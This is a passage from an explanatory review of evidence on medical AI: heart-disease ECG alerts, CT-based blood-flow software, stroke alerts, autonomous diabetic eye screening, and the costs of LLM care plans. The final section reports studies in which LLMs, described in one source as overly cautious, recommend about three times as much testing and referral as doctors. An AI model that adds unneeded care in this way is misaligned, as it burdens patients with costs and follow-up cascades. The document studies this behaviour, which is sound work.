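| New diagnoses, flagged patients | 19.5% v 14.5% | 13.0% v 8.9% |
| Echocardiograms, all patients | 19.2% v 18.2% | 17.1% v 17.3% |
| Echocardiograms, flagged patients | 49.6% v 38.1% | 36.7% v 42.5% |

Both trials found more disease with little or no increase in scanning overall. In the United States, clinicians scanned more of the flagged patients, though half still didn't get a scan. In Taiwan, doctors scanned no more flagged patients than before but seem to have chosen better which ones to scan. About 34% of the scans in flagged patients found a low ejection fraction, against 20% in the comparison group. This may be because more of the flagged patients saw a heart specialist (29.3% against 23.5%), although Tsai and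 colleagues decided to compare specialist visits only after seeing the data.

A smaller trial of 1,232 patients used an AI-enabled stethoscope and ECG to look for heart weakness linked to pregnancy. The tools raised the share of patients diagnosed from 2.0% to 4.1%, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*.

None of these results shows that patients live longer or feel better. In the Taiwanese hospital, 4.3% of patients whose doctors saw the AI's results died within 30 days, compared with 4.5% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A month is also too short to judge drugs that work over years. According to *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, neither of the two large trials was designed to show a benefit to patients.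 In the American trial, about 95% of patients with a new diagnosis received at least one relevant drug, but it is unknown whether the treatment helped them.

In *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (2024), Thao, Zhu and colleagues used a decision model to fill that gap. They took the number of diagnoses from the American trial and the effects of treatment from earlier drug trials. They assumed that AI adds $50 to the price of a $50 ECG and that everyone diagnosed gets treatment. In the model, AI raised lifetime spending by $386 per person and added 0.0139 QALYs, or about five days of healthy life. That works out to $27,858 per QALY, well under their threshold of $100,000. For patients outside hospital, AI raised spending by only $10 per person, or $1,651 per QALY.

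The health gain in this model looks too large. It is about 14 QALYs per 1,000 people, but the trial found only about three more people per 1,000 with an ejection fraction of 40% or less, the group treated in the model. Each of them would need more than four extra years of healthy life to account for that gain, but the model's total for people with a low ejection fraction is less than seven years. If each gained one year and the extra spending stayed the same, the ICER would be about $129,000 per QALY.

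Chance may also have inflated the model's count of extra diagnoses. Among patients the AI had not flagged, doctors found 24 of these cases in the AI group and 14 in the comparison group, and it is hard to see how the AI could have caused that difference. In an earlier model, ECG screening at age 65 cost $43,351 per QALY, according to *Historical Baseline Electrocardiogram Ascertainment Prior to Cancer Diagnosis*. AI screening raises spending overall in both models.

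### Blood flow from a CT scan

AI can save money more directly if it replaces an expensive test. Many people with chest pain have a CT scan of the heart's arteries, which shows where they are narrow but not whether a narrowing restricts blood flow. To find out, doctors often perform invasive angiography, a form of cardiac catheterisation. Many of these patients turn out not to need a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open) or bypass surgery.

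Software from the American company HeartFlow estimates blood flow from the CT scan the patient has already had. AI traces the arteries in the images, and a physics model simulates blood moving through them. The simulation gives the ratio of the pressure beyond a narrowing to the pressure before it. A ratio above 0.80 counts as normal, so the patient can usually avoid angiography. In 2017 NICE recommended the software and predicted that it would save the English health service £9.1 million a year.

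The FORECAST trial, reported by Nicholas Curzen and colleagues in *Fractional flow reserve derived from computed tomography coronary angiography* (2021), tested whether the savings were real. It randomly assigned 1,400 patients with stable chest pain at 11 British centres. One group had a CT scan first, followed by the blood-flow analysis if the scan showed an artery narrowed by at least 40%. The other group had the clinic's usual tests. HeartFlow paid for the trial but had no part in running it.

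The software reduced angiography. Over nine months, 19% of patients in the AI group had an angiogram, compared with 25% in the other group. The AI group also had fewer angiograms that found no serious blockage (30, compared with 62). But average spending on heart care was £114 higher in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Angina, quality of life and the rate of serious events were about the same in both groups.

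Before randomisation, doctors had recorded which test they would otherwise have ordered. The cost of the AI strategy varied with that choice.

| Test the doctor had planned | Patients | Average cost, AI group | Average cost, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive angiography | 94 | £3,702 | £3,958 |
| Stress test | 393 | £1,297 | £1,392 |
| CT scan | 912 | £1,527 | £1,272 |
| All patients | 1,399 | £1,605 | £1,491 |

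The AI strategy was cheaper when it replaced angiography or a stress test and more expensive when the patient would have had a CT scan anyway. These differences could be due to chance, but they make sense. NICE had recently made CT the usual first test, so for most patients the AI strategy added only the analysis. NICE had predicted savings by comparing the software with a pattern of care that was already going out of use.

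England's health service later paid for the software centrally. *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* (Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues, 2025) compared 35,688 patients who had a CT scan before their hospital had the software with 54,865 scanned afterwards. The study covered 27 hospitals. Two of its co-authors work for HeartFlow.

| Within two years, per 1,000 patients | Before | After |
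|---|---|---|
| Patients having invasive angiography | 160 | 149 |
| Patients having angiography but no stent or bypass | 87 | 73 |
| Other heart tests | 189 | 167 |
| Patients receiving a stent | 54 | 58 |
| Patients having a heart attack | 12 | 13 |
| Deaths | 32 | 29 |

The death rate was the same in both groups after adjustment for differences between them. This isn't surprising, because stents relieve angina in people with stable disease but haven't been shown to help them live longer. The software mainly helps patients by lowering their chance of an unnecessary invasive procedure.

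The adjusted risk of a heart attack was 18% higher after hospitals got the software. Fairbairn and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may explain this, since it overlapped more with the period after the software was introduced. The increase also wasn't statistically significant when they compared matched patients. But stents became more common, and stent procedures can cause heart attacks. Longer follow-up should help settle the question.

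The study didn't measure costs, but for every 1,000 patients, hospitals ordered about 143 analyses and did 33 fewer tests, including angiograms. That is about four analyses per avoided test, so the software would save money on testing only if four analyses cost less than the average avoided test. The extra stents would make a saving harder to achieve. Angiography was also becoming less common in England before the software arrived, so some of the drop in testing might have happened without it.

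Hospital trusts adopted the software slowly, even though it was free. After three years, 54 of 124 trusts were using it, and some had needed up to 36 months to set up the computer systems and data agreements.

### Saving minutes in heart attacks and strokes

In a heart attack caused by a blocked artery, heart muscle keeps dying until doctors reopen the artery, usually with a small balloon. The ARISE trial in Taiwan, with 43,234 patients, used AI to spot these heart attacks on ECGs and alert doctors. For emergency department patients, the median time from arrival to balloon treatment fell from 96 minutes to 82, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*.

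In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. A specialist can often remove the clot through a tube, a procedure called thrombectomy, but any delay lowers the patient's chance of recovery. Software from Viz.ai checks the CT scan for a blocked artery and, if it finds one, alerts the whole stroke team on their phones, usually within five minutes. The team can view the images and message each other in the same app.

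*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of this software at four Houston-area hospitals. Medicare was already paying hospitals extra to use such software. The researchers were reluctant to withhold it for long, so they chose a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital gets the software but at a different time. The hospitals switched it on about six weeks apart, in random order except that the main teaching hospital went last. The staggered start let the researchers separate the software's effect from a general trend towards faster care.

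| | Before (140 patients) | After (103 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to thrombectomy | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Living independently after 90 days | 32% | 42% |
| Deaths | 31% | 13% |

After adjustment, the software saved 11 minutes, nearly all of it between the CT scan and the start of the procedure. The trial can't show how much of this came from the AI and how much from the messaging app. Time to clot-dissolving drugs and length of hospital stay didn't clearly change.

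The fall in deaths is implausibly large for a saving of 11 minutes. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues say the reason is unclear, and note that fewer patients in the later group had blockages in the internal carotid artery, which are especially dangerous. The increase in independence could be due to chance. A more realistic effect of treating people 11 minutes sooner would be an increase in independence from 32% to 34%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 17,000 patients to detect that.

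Later studies also found faster treatment, but their designs were weaker. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (2026), a study of 970 patients in western Sweden, found that the median time from scan to thrombectomy fell from 47 minutes to 35 after hospitals introduced a different product. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (2025), by Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, found that treatment also became faster at an American centre with 222 patients, though one author works for Viz.ai. Both studies compared earlier patients with later ones, so other improvements in stroke care may explain part of the change.

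### What the successful alerts have in common

Alerts for heart attack and stroke flag urgent conditions that have effective treatments, and they go to a team whose job is to respond. They also need to be correct fairly often. *CATalyze-AI*, a study of stroke transfers, lists a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 92.9% for one product that reads scans of the brain's arteries. If one in ten people scanned had a blocked large artery, about 59% of the product's alerts would be correct. The 41% that were false would waste little time, because a specialist can check the images on a phone.

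Other tools lack at least one of these features. A weak heart without symptoms is treatable but not urgent, and American clinicians left half the flagged patients without a scan. Sepsis is urgent and treatable, but most alerts from the widely used sepsis model were false.

The Taiwanese mortality alert is a counterexample. It has the best evidence of saving lives, but its warnings didn't specify a disease or a treatment. Most of the warnings were also false alarms in one sense, because 77% of the flagged patients in the comparison group were still alive after 90 days even though their physicians never saw a warning.

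The treatment threshold helps to explain why such an alert could still work. Watching a patient more closely does little harm if the patient is fine, so a 23% risk of death is more than enough to justify it. False alarms would matter much more if the alert led straight to surgery. Physicians also received a warning for fewer than one patient in ten, so they had less reason to ignore the warnings. The share of alerts that are correct may therefore matter less than how often they interrupt doctors and how much harm or work the response involves.

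This explanation rests on one trial whose result barely reached statistical significance. A useful next trial would repeat it in another country and add a third group, in which physicians receive the same number of warnings but based on a simple score of pulse, blood pressure and other routine measurements. If those patients did as well as those in the AI group, the benefit would come from prompting a doctor to look again, and hospitals could get it without buying the AI.

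## Autonomous eye screening for people with diabetes

Some AI systems that screen people with diabetes for eye disease decide without a doctor whether a patient needs to see a specialist, whereas AI that flags a stroke or a weak heart still relies on a doctor to decide what happens next. The eye-screening systems are therefore a good test of whether AI can save money by replacing specialists' labour.

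### A treatable disease that many people don't have checked

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels can leak and make the centre of the retina swell, or fragile new ones can grow and bleed. The disease often develops 10 to 15 years after diabetes begins (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Screening in Urban China*). It affects about 30% of people with diabetes and is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults (Retinal Physician, *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*). Laser treatment, injections into the eye and surgery can slow the damage but usually can't undo it, so most programmes screen people every year to find the disease before they notice a problem.

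Many people miss these examinations. Only 35% to 72% of young Americans with diabetes get the recommended screening, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024). Some who miss it don't know they need it, and others can't find the time or transport for another appointment. In China, fewer than 20% of people with diabetes are screened, according to *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

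An autonomous system lets patients have the examination at a clinic they already visit. A staff member photographs both retinas, and the software checks whether the pictures are clear enough to read. If they are, it usually reports within about ten minutes whether the patient has disease that needs a specialist. Patients with a positive result get a referral, and the others come back for their next routine screening.

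The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in April 2018, after a trial of 900 patients in which its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the results, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as an exceptional arrangement.

### Young people in Baltimore

Wolf and colleagues tested IDx-DR in the ACCESS trial (unrelated to the Medicare payment programme of the same name), which randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre in Baltimore. All 81 patients in the AI group had the AI eye examination. In the comparison group, staff explained why eye examinations matter and referred patients to an eye specialist, but only 18 of 82 (22%) went within six months.

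The AI flagged 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw a specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the other group, but the groups aren't directly comparable because the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the others knew only that they were due an examination.

Similar numbers of patients saw a specialist in each group, 16 with AI and 18 without. None of the 18 had diabetic eye disease. In the AI group, a retina specialist reviewed the photographs and found that the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease and 15 were false alarms. The clinic therefore screened everybody without using more of the specialists' time, and the patients who saw a specialist were more likely to need one.

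Whether AI screening saves money depends on how many patients would otherwise have seen a specialist. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 economic evaluations, including ones that price an AI examination at $33 and an American specialist's at $172. At those prices, sending 22 of every 100 young people to a specialist would cost about $3,800. Screening all 100 with AI and sending 20 to a specialist would cost more, about $6,700, because most of those screened would not otherwise have seen a specialist. AI would be cheaper if about 40 or more of the 100 would have seen one anyway.

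### Specialists' time in Bangladesh

Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) measured labour more directly in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, which took place at a clinic in Bangladesh where three specialists had far more patients than they could see. All 993 eligible patients with diabetes had an AI examination. On 51 randomly chosen days, patients the AI cleared could leave without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, patients saw a specialist regardless of the AI's result.

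On the AI days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour, 40% more than the 1.14 it completed on the other days. Judging from the trial's totals, the specialists themselves saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour on both kinds of day, so the gain came from the 331 patients whom the AI examined alone.

More examinations didn't lead to more treatment. With AI, the clinic scheduled 0.61 treatments a day for diabetic eye disease, compared with 0.70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Productivity rose because another patient was always waiting to take the free place. A clinic with fixed appointments would have to add slots or cut specialists' hours to benefit. Both this trial and ACCESS had an author affiliated with Digital Diagnostics.

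### How many referred patients see a specialist

A randomised trial with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania found that AI screening almost doubled attendance after a referral, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's announcement *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Among patients with disease that needed a specialist, 35.9% attended within eight weeks after AI screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. Those in the AI group who attended also went sooner, after an average of 10.9 days compared with 36.9, according to ICEH's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Patients in the AI group got their results immediately and talked to a health worker in person, while the others got a phone call weeks later, so the in-person conversation may explain part of the difference.

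Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, pooled six earlier studies and found that patients were 1.9 times as likely to take up a referral when screening used AI. They rate the evidence as low-certainty. Some of the studies also added reminders or phone calls, and two, including ACCESS, compared patients the AI had flagged with patients who had a routine referral.

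A Rwandan trial in the same review better isolates the effect of immediate results. The AI read every patient's photographs, but half of those it flagged learned the result immediately, while the other half waited three to five days for a human grader. Attendance was 51.5% among patients told immediately and 39.6% among those who waited. A human grader at the clinic could give equally fast results, but few clinics could afford to keep one on hand.

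These figures count patients who attended an appointment. Neither the pooled analysis nor the Tanzanian announcements report how many then had treatment, so it isn't known how much sight the extra appointments saved. Even with AI, almost two-thirds of the Tanzanian patients who needed a specialist hadn't seen one after eight weeks.

### What a screen costs in different countries

The prices in the table come from Leigh and colleagues' economic review and are in US dollars, except for Australia's. They aren't fully comparable, because some cover only reading the photographs and others include staff, equipment or follow-up.

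| Evaluation | With AI | With a human | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2024 | $33 | $164 | Cheaper |
| Australia, 2024 | A$12.20 | A$70.55 (optometrist) | Cost-effective |
| Singapore, 2020 | $66 | $77 | Cheaper |
| Shanghai, 2023 | $9.60 | $10.10 | Not cost-effective |
| Rural China, 2022 | $1.45 | $3.21 | Dominant |
| Thailand, 2023 | $1.00 | $1.70 | Cost-effective |

The largest saving per patient is in Norway, where AI replaces an examination by an ophthalmologist, but *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* reports that this study was a pilot with 33 women. *Is Artificial Intelligence the Cost-Saving Lens to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports that in a US model of low-income patients, AI cut five-year spending per person from $2,083 to $1,597 with almost no change in QALYs. The model assumed that patients were more likely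 to attend follow-up after AI screening.

In Singapore, the cheapest option used both AI and human graders. Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, estimated that screening would cost $62 per patient per year if the AI cleared normal photographs and a human checked the rest, $4 less than with AI alone. The human check raised specificity from 81.8% to 99.6%, which reduces unnecessary referrals from 182 to about 4 per 1,000 people without the disease. Because graders look only at the flagged photographs, the check costs less than the referrals it prevents. In the Singapore model of breast screening, AI alone also cost more than AI with a human reader.

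### Why the same software can save or lose money

Grading the photographs costs $26 per person in Singapore, more than 20 times as much as in Shanghai, according to Lin, Ma and colleagues. Suppose both cities buy the same software for $5 per person, and it wrongly refers five more healthy people per 100 than human graders do. If each of those referrals leads to a $60 examination, they would add $3 per person screened.

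| Per person screened | Singapore | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Grading cost avoided | $26.00 | $1.30 |
| Software | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Extra follow-up | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Effect on spending | $18.00 less | $6.70 more |

At these invented prices, AI saves money only where human grading costs more than $8 per person. Shanghai's programme avoids a loss because its software costs only about 67 cents per person. But AI saves it only 50 cents per screening, because grading is less than a fifth of the programme's labour cost of $7.20 per person. Staff still have to register patients, test their vision and take the photographs.

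In the Shanghai model, AI lowers lifetime spending by $83 per person. Screening with AI costs 50 cents less a year for up to 30 years, which accounts for no more than $15 of that. Most of the rest presumably comes from not treating patients whom the AI misses. The average person loses about two days of healthy life. AI saves $15,217 for each QALY lost, which is less than the $22,600 that Lin, Ma and colleagues set as the minimum acceptable saving.

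This model puts AI at a disadvantage by assuming that human graders never make a mistake and that the AI finds only 80.5% of patients with sight-threatening disease. The Thai evaluation, by contrast, assumed that graders find 73.7% and the AI 95%. Several of its authors had financial ties to Google, which developed the AI.

The other assumption is that AI doesn't affect how many patients attend after a referral. If attendance rose by a quarter, AI in Shanghai would save money and improve health. In the Rwandan trial, immediate results raised attendance by 30%. If Shanghai's patients responded similarly, AI would be worth using there mainly because its results are fast, even though it saves little labour.

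### The most accurate setting and the best value

This kind of AI gives each photograph a score, and its users choose the score above which a patient gets a referral. Lowering that cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 1,100 cut-offs for one AI in a model based on 251,535 people in a Chinese screening programme.

| | Most accurate setting | Best-value setting |
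|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| Specificity | 87.7% | 80.4% |

The most accurate setting had the best overall balance of sensitivity and specificity. Compared with that setting, the best-value setting added 839 QALYs over 30 years and cost $14.8 million more, or about $17,700 per QALY. About 7.4% of the people screened had disease that needed a referral. At that rate, switching to the best-value setting would find about 22 more patients per 10,000 people screened and wrongly refer about 680 more people. The switch can still be worthwhile because an unnecessary referral costs far less than a case of blindness. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that in poor rural areas of China, one more case of blindness costs as much as 13.6 extra referrals.

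The best sensitivity setting depends on how much a country will pay for a gain in health. Wang and colleagues used a threshold of $30,828 per QALY, three times China's output per person, and a lower threshold would favour a less sensitive setting. The best sensitivity was also higher in Chinese cities (96.9%) than in rural areas (94.7%), where the disease was less common among the people screened.

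A setting that saves money can also lose too much health to be worthwhile. Of the settings the study shortlisted, the one that saved the most cut spending by $5.5 million but lost 1,490 QALYs. That is a saving of about $3,700 per QALY lost, while the model values a QALY at up to $30,828.

### Unreadable photographs, other diseases and low use

A person still has to examine patients whose photographs the software can't read. In ACCESS, every photograph was readable, but the patients were young. In three of the studies that Leigh and colleagues pooled, between 29% and 58% of images were unreadable, and two others excluded such images. If a third of patients need a specialist because their photographs are unreadable, much of the labour saving disappears. Drops that widen the pupils can help, and cameras and software may be improving. AEYE Health's *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026) reports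 that taking one picture per eye produced readable images for 99% of patients, though the company sells the system.

A specialist may also notice diseases that the software doesn't screen for. The system in the Bangladeshi trial diagnosed only diabetic eye disease, so its "absent" result didn't mean a patient's eyes were healthy. Some newer systems also check for signs of glaucoma, which damages the nerve at the back of the eye. *From Algorithm to Care*, an article on glaucoma screening, recommends a separate examination for people whose cataracts make the photographs unreadable, because they may also have glaucoma.

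Screening can also produce more referrals than specialists can handle. According to Retinal Physician, about 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries, while most ophthalmologists work in rich ones. AI can save specialists from having to read normal photographs, but it can't give injections or operate. A country with too few specialists may need to spend more on treatment before better screening can prevent much blindness.

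In the United States, insurers pay for autonomous eye screening under its own billing code, but use still seems low. Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system, while about 34 million people in the country have diabetes. A 2020 analysis in Leigh and colleagues' economic review found that existing financial arrangements gave private practices too little reason to adopt it.

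Small clinics may have too few patients to cover the fixed costs. In one US evaluation in that review, the estimated cost of buying, installing, supporting and housing a system was $25,800 per site over a year. A clinic paid $33 per examination would need about 780 patients a year to recover that, before paying anyone to take the photographs. Some makers instead charge per patient, and one price in the review is $25. That would leave the clinic $8 per examination for the camera, the room and the staff.

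## Whether AI recommends more tests and referrals than doctors order

In a recent comparison, LLMs recommended tests and referrals that would cost about three times as much as those in doctors' own plans. An LLM that reviews a whole case can suggest any test, drug or referral, whereas eye-screening AI can only recommend a visit to a specialist. The LLM's effect on spending therefore depends on how much care it recommends and how much of that a clinician orders.

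### Care plans for 200 visits

Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University and colleagues published the comparison in *NEJM AI* in autumn 2026. They tested 24 AI systems on 200 notes from real outpatient and emergency visits in the United States, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). Each system received the information the patient had arrived with and wrote a plan, and the researchers compared it with the plan in the doctor's note. They used other LLMs to list the orders in both plans, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). They then priced the tests and referrals at 2026 Medicare rates.

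The table shows averages per visit for the 20 general-purpose systems. The referral costs are the totals minus the cost of tests.

| Per visit | Doctors | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | $71 | $176 |
| Referrals | $26 | $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |
| New medicines | 0.59 | 1.14 |

Tests and referrals make up all of the $217 difference, about half each, so it doesn't seem to include the price of the extra medicines. The cheapest system averaged $209 a visit and the most expensive $599.

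Doctors ordered no tests in 66.5% of the visits. The AI systems recommended tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the system, equal to 30% to 53% of all visits. They most often recommended routine blood tests, such as a blood count, a metabolic panel, and checks of cholesterol and thyroid function.

The other four systems were built for medicine, and their plans cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the doctors', according to *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors* (Yesil, 2026). Asking for cost-conscious plans lowered the average to 2.5 times the doctors' cost. Asking for as little care as was safe lowered it to 1.4 times, or about $136, which removed more than four-fifths of the excess over the doctors' cost. The study didn't measure patients' health, so it can't show whether the stricter instruction also removed tests that patients needed.

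Healio's *Overly cautious ChatGPT inaccurate at prescribing correct treatment* (2024) describes a study in which ChatGPT was more likely than emergency doctors to recommend unnecessary X-rays and antibiotics.

### Why AI spent less in some simulations

These results seem to contradict Microsoft's simulation, in which MAI-DxO spent 19% less on diagnosis than doctors did. The results differ partly because the patients were different. Microsoft used medical puzzles on which doctors spent almost $3,000 per case, so choosing tests better could save a lot. In Aran's study, doctors spent nothing on tests in two-thirds of visits, so AI could save money on tests only in the remaining third, where the doctors' tests averaged about $212 a visit.

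MAI-DxO also had instructions to avoid expensive tests. Without those instructions, OpenAI's o3 spent more than twice as much as the doctors on Microsoft's cases, similar to what Aran and colleagues found.

Another reason is that benchmarks that score only the final diagnosis don't reward a model for ordering fewer tests. *MedAction* (2026) describes a model trained to diagnose patients over several rounds of tests. The table compares it with two other models on 100 hard cases, using Medicare prices.

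| | Correct diagnoses | Cost of tests per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 46% | $841 | $1,827 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 62% | $1,162 | $1,875 |
| MedAction | 70% | $1,011 | $1,444 |

MedAction was more accurate than o3-mini and 13% cheaper, so greater accuracy doesn't always require more spending. But training raised the model's spending by 20%, because the trained model investigated each case for an average of 4.1 rounds instead of 3.0.

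Some simulations also make the AI wait for test results. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) used this kind of simulation to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on four acute cases, including a stroke and pneumonia. The AI ordered the most informative tests early, and it matched or outperformed medical students on speed and diagnostic accuracy. An AI that only writes a plan faces no penalty for adding another test, and it may include tests that an earlier result would have made unnecessary.

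An AI that orders tests one at a time can order too many scans and still miss a disease that a cheap blood test would have revealed. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested AI agents on records of real emergency visits for chest pain, on which physicians spent an average of $613 per case. Several agents kept ordering a test, most often a CT scan of the blood vessels, after the software showed that no result was available. When they failed to diagnose a heart attack, they had typically looked at about one troponin result out of three. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle into the blood, and doctors repeat the test because an early result can be normal.

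### Whether the doctors had ordered too little

A more expensive plan may be better. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans in Aran's study included care that guidelines support and the doctor had left out. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found that doctors failed to test some patients at high risk of a heart attack. But their model selected particular patients for a particular test, which is different from recommending routine blood tests in up to half of all visits.

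*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) separates useful care from waste, which a cost comparison can't do, by scoring whether recommendations miss necessary care or add unnecessary care. It covers decisions about whether patients can look after themselves, whether they need a visit, and whether they need tests or a referral. Physicians made few errors of either kind, while most LLMs recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. This makes it less likely that the gap in Aran's study is mainly due to doctors testing too little.

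*Language models rarely recommend unnecessary tests* (Blizovsky, 2026), a Hebrew-language article, describes an Israeli study that is more favourable to AI. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Clalit, a large health organisation, tested six LLMs on advice from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against tests and treatments that seldom help. They turned 15 of the campaign's recommendations into 225 written cases. In some cases the test or treatment was unnecessary, and in matching cases an added detail justified it.

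*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that LLMs recommended unnecessary care in only 5.4% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6%. They did much worse where doctors themselves disagree, recommending unnecessary ECGs for low-risk patients in 28.3% of responses and unnecessary ultrasound scans of small thyroid lumps in 42.8%. In identical cases, some LLMs recommended an unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and others up to 80% of the time.

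Both studies could be right. Choosing Wisely began publishing its advice in 2012, so the LLMs have probably learned it, and each case was built around a known example of overuse. In Aran's study, the AI had to write a whole plan. An LLM might correctly reject a back scan when the case is about back scans, but still add a blood panel when asked for a whole plan.

Doctors who know more tend to provide slightly less unnecessary care. ABIM (2026), the board that certifies US specialists in internal medicine, compared doctors by their scores on its knowledge test. Among patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter, 28.6% received a service that rarely helps, compared with 31% of patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. ABIM has an interest in showing that its test matters.

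The notes in Aran's study may also omit good reasons for not testing. A patient might have refused a blood test or had the same one a month earlier, and the doctor could see how ill the patient looked. Abaluck and colleagues point out that reviewers of notes can't account for information that the clinician missed or chose not to record. Some orders may also have gone into a hospital's ordering system without appearing in the note, in which case the doctors' $97 is too low. The notes came from a public collection, which could bias the comparison in the other direction. If the LLMs had seen them in training, their plans would probably have been more like the doctors' than they would be for new patients.

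### How much of the advice clinicians would follow

The full $217 applies only if someone orders everything the AI recommends. The table shows the amount if clinicians accept a smaller share of the difference.

| Share accepted | Extra cost per visit | Total per visit | Extra cost per 100 million visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $22 | $119 | $2.2 billion |
| 20% | $43 | $140 | $4.3 billion |
| 50% | $109 | $206 | $10.9 billion |
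| 100% | $217 | $314 | $21.7 billion |

In the Nairobi trial, clinicians fully followed 20% of the red alerts that experts reviewed. Those alerts warned of possible mistakes, so clinicians might respond differently to a list of optional tests. They might also accept cheap blood tests more readily than referrals. If they accepted half of the extra tests and a tenth of the extra referrals, spending would rise by about $64 a visit.

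How the AI is instructed could affect spending more than how often clinicians reject its recommendations. If it were told to recommend as little care as is safe, the care it recommended beyond what doctors order would cost about $39 a visit, and clinicians who accepted 20% of that would add about $8. But a hospital paid for each service would have little financial reason to give that instruction. Doctors may also worry that ignoring a written recommendation would count against them in court if the patient turned out to be ill.

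Aran and colleagues conclude that the clinician who has seen the patient should still decide what to order. Their results raise more concern about autonomous AI, which could order everything in its plan, than about AI that advises a clinician. With clinicians in charge, some of the extra spending would pay for useful care, such as tests that guidelines support but the doctors had left out.

### Care cascades

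These figures leave out what happens after a test, including care cascades, the further testing or treatment that follows an abnormal result. Dean Ariel, a researcher at Clalit, gives the example of an unnecessary MRI that shows a bulging disc. The disc may be causing no symptoms, but the patient now worries about it and may have it treated. Extra surveillance after AI-assisted colonoscopy is another example.

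Routine blood panels can start cascades because they measure many things at once. Laboratories usually set the normal range to include 95% of healthy people, so 5% of healthy people fall outside it on any one measurement. If a panel has n independent measurements, the chance that a healthy person has at least one abnormal result is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

A standard metabolic panel has 14 measurements. If each independently had a 5% chance of falling outside the normal range in a healthy person, the chance of at least one abnormal result would be 51%. The true chance is lower because the measurements tend to rise and fall together, and doctors can ignore a result that is only just outside the range. But even a few follow-ups can cost more than the panels. Suppose 100 healthy people each have a $10 panel, for a total of $1,000. If doctors repeat it for 20 of them and send five for a $300 scan, the follow-up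 costs $1,700.

Bouck and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Low Value Testing With Subsequent Health Care Use*, studied the care that followed testing in low-risk patients who had an annual check-up. Physician's Weekly reports that patients who had a chest X-ray, an ECG or a cervical smear at or soon after the check-up were more likely to have specialist visits, further tests and procedures over the next 90 and 180 days. The study did not assign the tests at random, so some patients may have had health concerns that led to both the test and the later care.

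The total cost of unnecessary care is uncertain. ABIM cites an estimate of $100 billion a year for the United States, which is less than 2% of health spending. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) cites a range of 10% to 30% of health spending, which would be at least $570 billion a year. The gap probably reflects different definitions of unnecessary care, and neither estimate separates out the cost of cascades.

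### Orders in live use

AI doesn't always lead to more testing when clinicians see real patients. In the Nigerian clinics that Abaluck and colleagues studied, health workers who read the LLM's feedback dropped some tests that would have been negative and added others, but they didn't detect significantly more disease. AI can therefore change which tests patients get without much changing spending or health.

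Trials of narrower AI had better results. When AI was used to check ECGs for signs of a weak heart, doctors found more disease while ordering about the same number of heart scans overall. That AI flagged a small group of patients for one specific test, whereas an LLM that comments on every visit has many more chances to suggest something unnecessary.

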